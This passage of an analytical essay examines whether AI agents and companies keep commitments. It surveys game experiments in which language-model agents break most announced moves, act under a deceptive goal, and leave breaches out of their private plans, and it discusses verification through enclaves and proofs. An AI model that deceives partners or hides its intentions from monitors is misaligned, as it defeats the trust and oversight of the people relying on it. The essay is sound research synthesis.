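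Companies joined the White House commitments in three waves, in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024. Researchers could score each company's conduct month by month and see whether it improved after that company signed, compared with companies that had not yet signed. A clear improvement would show that signing made a difference, but not whether that difference depended on the other parties. To test that, researchers would need a case in which a prominent signatory openly broke a promise that was hard to keep, such as by abandoning a pause halfway through, and would then need to check whether the others kept theirs.

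## Agreements among AI agents

Many of the companies that signed these pledges also sell AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks for somebody. When two agents make a deal, saying that both have committed themselves can mean quite different things. Suppose the skippers in the bay stay ashore this season and let software run their boats.

The north skipper might install a short program that shuts off the winch at ten tonnes. The program makes no decision, so it doesn't need a reason to comply. Only the skipper needs one, when he chooses the program.

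He might instead put a language model in charge, one that its developer has trained to keep its commitments. Whether the model stops fishing depends on how strong that trained disposition is in the situation. The disposition may operate only while the south boat complies, or it may persist when twenty tonnes are already on the quay. "A reason to comply" could then mean either whatever triggers the disposition or something that really counts in favour of stopping and that the model responds to.

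The model may instead have negotiated the quota on the north skipper's behalf. In that case, the promise is the skipper's, and so is the reason to keep it. The model is like a clerk who signs an order for a thousand barrels but does not personally owe anyone a barrel.

### Reasons or only dispositions

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can act for a reason. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, argued that a machine might do the right thing but not for the right reason. They held that acting for a reason requires either beliefs and desires or the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an act, and they thought machines would have neither. Patrick Butlin has since argued, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, that some systems do act for reasons in a modest sense. These systems learn from reward and use a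 model of their surroundings to compare the results of possible actions before choosing one.

Even if Butlin is right, a system that acts for reasons need not have obligations. Scanlon's Principle F requires a promisor to intend to give an assurance and to know that the other party wants it, so it can apply to a language model only if the model has intentions and knowledge. On Shiffrin's view, a promisor transfers the right to decide what he will do. A model whose owner can stop or rewrite it at any moment doesn't seem to have that right to transfer, even if it has a rich mental life.

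A party that only wants to predict what the north boat will do can study its disposition to comply and ignore the dispute about reasons. The dispute matters more when the disposition fails. A skipper who no longer feels like keeping his word still has the same reason to keep it, and others can appeal to that reason. If a model has only a disposition to comply and retraining removes it, others have nothing left in the model to appeal to.

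### What models do after announcing a plan

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine language models what they had supposedly announced in a game and what the other players had announced, then asked for their moves. The models played six games once each, including one about a shared lake and one about a shared fund. On average, their moves differed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models departed from their announcements 72.9 per cent of the time on average when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

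Few people would call all of these broken promises. The researchers wrote the announcements and tested every possible combination, including some in which all the players announced catches that would destroy the lake, so that keeping their word would help nobody. A model that ignores an announcement it never made is rather like the skipper with the forged signature, who breaks no obligation by ignoring it. The prompt also told every model to maximise its own payout.

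Another model rated the written reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announcement. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness that the move contradicted the announcement. A person who breaks a promise for money has often weighed the promise first, but in these cases the announcement seems to have had no weight. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may process things that it doesn't write down.

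In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own announcements. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its real move. All five then saw what everyone had done. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma in which five people at a restaurant split the bill equally. The cheap dish gives 5 units of pleasure and costs 2, while the expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Choosing the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more units of pleasure and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to his share of the bill, so he is better off choosing it whatever the others order. But if all five choose it, each ends up with a net gain of 2, compared with 3 if they all choose the cheap dish.

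In groups with a single model, GPT agents broke their announcements 96.7 per cent of the time in this game and Llama agents 98.4 per cent, but they did so in opposite ways. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. A high rate of broken announcements therefore does not show that agents exploited one another.

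A low rate of broken announcements can mean that agents have stopped promising restraint, rather than that they complied. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they no longer broke their announcements, because they now announced the expensive dish. The agents' ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while everyone still earned 2.

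A lone Llama agent did much worse. If its four companions always ordered the expensive dish, it would get 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering the cheap one. We can therefore use its average payoff to work out how often it ordered the cheap dish.

| Four companions | When Llama announced | Llama's average payoff | Implied share of cheap orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | First | 0.82 | 31% |
| GPT | Last | 0.23 | 47% |
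| Claude | First | 0.02 | 52% |
| Claude | Last | −0.10 | 55% |

The same assumption is probably close to the truth, since it gives the companions 2.37 and 2.62 when Llama announced first, which are the averages that Shi and colleagues report. They explain the result by saying that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. If so, Llama's compliance depends on whether the others sign and hardly at all on whether they default, since the gap in payoffs lasted all ten rounds. But when Llama agents played only with each other, they ordered the cheap dish when their companions had announced the expensive one. Trust in announcements can't explain that, and Llama may simply have been more inclined than the other models to order the cheap dish.

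Every agent in these games had to announce something, so none met a partner who refused to. They did see one another break announcements. When Claude agents played the restaurant game together, they broke every announcement in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. The drop might be a response to having been cheated, but every agent had also just cheated, and the study has no comparison group whose partners had kept their word.

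The evidence about default comes from a study without promises, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which models played a series of changing partners whose recent record they could see. The models defaulted between 80 and 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defaulted in its last round. They also complied less with a partner that had just complied than with one that had no record, so they weren't simply reciprocating. Whether a prior promise would have made them slower to default is still unknown. The experiment proposed earlier for human pairs could test this, and it would be cheap to run with agents.

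### Models that write and read programs

Tennenholtz and others imagined programs that decide whether to comply based on the text of the other side's program. For a long time people wrote such programs by hand, but language models can now write them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked that models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would comply for ten rounds against a partner that always complied. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

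This tests only the first of the four cases, where the other party complies. A program that always complies and one that retaliates after a single default both count as compliant, though a partner most needs to know which of the two it is dealing with.

In the main experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for each other to read. Two agents played ten matches of ten rounds each, using the high-temptation prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Before a match, each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous match, described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. During the match, each program could also read the opponent's current code. The researchers gave agents one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped.

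In the first match, the programs made heavy use of the opponent's code. After that they used it much less, and they became shorter and simpler. Most agents settled on versions of tit-for-tat, a policy that complies in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. So the agents mostly made their compliance conditional on the other side's conduct, although they could have made it conditional on the other side's program. This was sensible, because a ten-round match gives a program time to respond to a default. But it also makes the experiment little guide to a game played only once, where an agent can respond to the other side only by reading its program.

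Agents with the cooperative goal lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if each type became more common when it earned more than average. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mix determined which emerged. In a second game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, plain score-maximisers displaced both other types from every starting mix. Tit-for-tat is easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma but hard to write for the coin game, which may explain the difference.

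In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also let one agent's policy depend on another's. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes code in response, runs the two against each other, and revises its own code based on the errors and scores. Then the other agent does the same. Pairs quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, including one where each player could lose 30 points for a mismatch. In a harder game, in which two agents had to gather food together, their results were still rising and falling at the end.

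Both players always received the same payoff in the simple games, and the food game also required them to work together, so neither could gain by cheating. Only the program's author read the opponent's code, while writing the program; the finished program does not read it. If the opponent later switches to a different program, the first one carries on as before, so this method helps with coordination but does not protect against default.

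### Contracts that move the payoffs

Agents can also agree to change their rewards. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let learning agents make enforceable contracts. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between the agents based on their actions, and the rule takes effect if the others accept it. The transfers neither create nor destroy reward.

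Suppose that in the first prisoner's dilemma in the bay, where T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1, a boat that defaults while the other complies must pay the other 1.5. This is the compensation rule from the discussion of breach costs, except that software can collect the payment automatically. Each boat then does better by 0.5 if it complies, whatever the other does.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proved that if agents can observe everything that happens and have a rich enough choice of contracts, rational play always leads to the highest total reward. In simulations of problems such as pollution and shared resources, the agents they trained learned to reach or nearly reach that total.

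But the proposer can take most of the gain, as with the lottery that the north crew's device offered earlier. Suppose the north boat adds a fee of 0.9 that the south boat pays whatever happens. The fee doesn't change either boat's incentive to comply. The south boat gets 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, still more than the 2 it would get from mutual default, so it should accept. According to *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), learning agents have converged on outcomes where the proposer of the contract takes almost all of the gain.

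Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of getting six language models to comply, in four games that included the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and each then accepted or rejected the winning contract. In another version, the agents voted on a mediator, a published rule that would act for the agents that delegated their decisions to it, based on which agents had delegated. The table shows the average payoff, scaled so that 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defaults and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone complies.

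| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 7% |
| Changing partners with a detailed record | 23% |
| Changing partners with a simple record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Without a contract or mediator, the newer models nearly always defaulted. The contracts worked well because most of them made it unnecessary to trust the other party. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made complying at least as good as defaulting whatever the other party did, and in a public-goods game 94 per cent did. A mediator is a commitment conditional on signing. In the two games where the proposed mediators worked best, handing over the decision to them was an equilibrium between 80 and 89 per cent of the time. Two of the weaker models often failed to hand over their decision even when doing so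 would have benefited them.

The gains from contracts were uneven here too. Gemini 3 Flash, answering without written reasoning, averaged 114 per cent on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had complied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes too generous. Rejecting every contract and then defaulting remains an equilibrium, so a contract helps only agents that expect the others to accept it.

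### What a partner can check

In these experiments, the researchers' software enforced each contract and ran each program as written. Agents outside a laboratory would have to check for themselves that this was happening.

The first obstacle is that a language model is not a readable program. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and Lin and colleagues explain that a list of those numbers is a poor description of a policy. Two networks can behave alike with entirely different numbers, and reordering a network's units changes the list but not the behaviour. A network that took another network's numbers as input would also have to be larger than that network, so two networks could not each take the other's numbers as input.

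A partner might instead ask to see the model's private reasoning, but this would not reliably expose cheating. When GPT and Llama agents in the restaurant game did not do what they had announced, the breach was already in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. When GPT agents broke their word in a game about who would volunteer to bear a cost, it was in their plans in only 4.5 per cent of cases.

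Cryptography can show that a particular model is running even if nobody understands the model. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that can certify to outsiders which code is running inside them. On recent Nvidia chips, enclaves slow a language model by at most 7 per cent. Someone can attack an enclave, for instance by inferring its secrets from the timing of its operations. A mathematical proof that a model produced a given output removes the need to trust the chip, but in 2023 Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs could handle only small models like GPT-2 and made them 10 to 20 times slower.

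These methods help with the problem of replacement, because the certificate no longer matches if the north skipper retrains his model after the deal or puts a different one on the boat. But a partner has to keep checking, and a matching certificate doesn't show what the model will do. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in one of the six games and broke 62 per cent of its announcements in another, presumably without any change to its weights.

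A device can also check only the information it receives. Suppose a contract automatically fines a boat that lands more than ten tonnes of fish. If the crew tampers with the scales or moves fish to another boat at sea, the program will run correctly but impose no fine. Sun and colleagues point out that users may give false reports to an honest mediator, and that a mediator with its own interests may take bribes to certify something untrue. The usual alternative to proof is to watch for breaches and penalise them, which works badly when a party can gain more from a single breach than it would lose from any penalty.

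### Who is bound

If the skipper made the promise, many of these problems become his. Installing a different model doesn't release him from his promise of ten tonnes, just as firing the clerk wouldn't release a company from an order for barrels.

The law mostly attributes what AI agents agree to or say to the people or companies that use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no person knew of or reviewed what the agents did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

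It is harder to say what the bound party knew or intended. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered sales of cryptocurrency that trading software had made at about 250 times the market price. The platform had cancelled the sales, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court asked what the programmer of the other side's software had known, since the software had no knowledge of its own, and held the platform to the sales. That approach suits a program whose author can say what it would do, but the developer of a language model often can't, and the skipper who uses it may know even less.

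An agent may not remember the deal, either. Schlegel and Sun see forgetting as useful because a buyer's agent could inspect a secret, decline to buy it and provably erase what it had learned, so sellers could show their goods without fear of theft. But an agent could also erase a promise this way. If the north skipper's agent starts each week with an empty memory, a disposition to keep its promises will have no effect unless somebody tells it what it promised. The skipper is still bound by the deal, so he is responsible for keeping the record.

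People also make promises to machines, and a 1996 experiment by Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters suggests that they take those promises fairly seriously. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a computer after discussing what to do. They kept their promises to a text-only computer as often as to a person, but less often to a computer with more human features. In a 1999 follow-up from the same group, however, people cooperated with a human-looking agent about as much as with a real person, and less with agents that looked like dogs.

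Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in 2021, in games without promises, that people expected an AI system to cooperate as much as a person would but were less willing to cooperate in return. The participants may have thought that a machine has nothing to lose. But when a machine acts for someone, a person who breaks a promise made to it makes its owner bear the loss.
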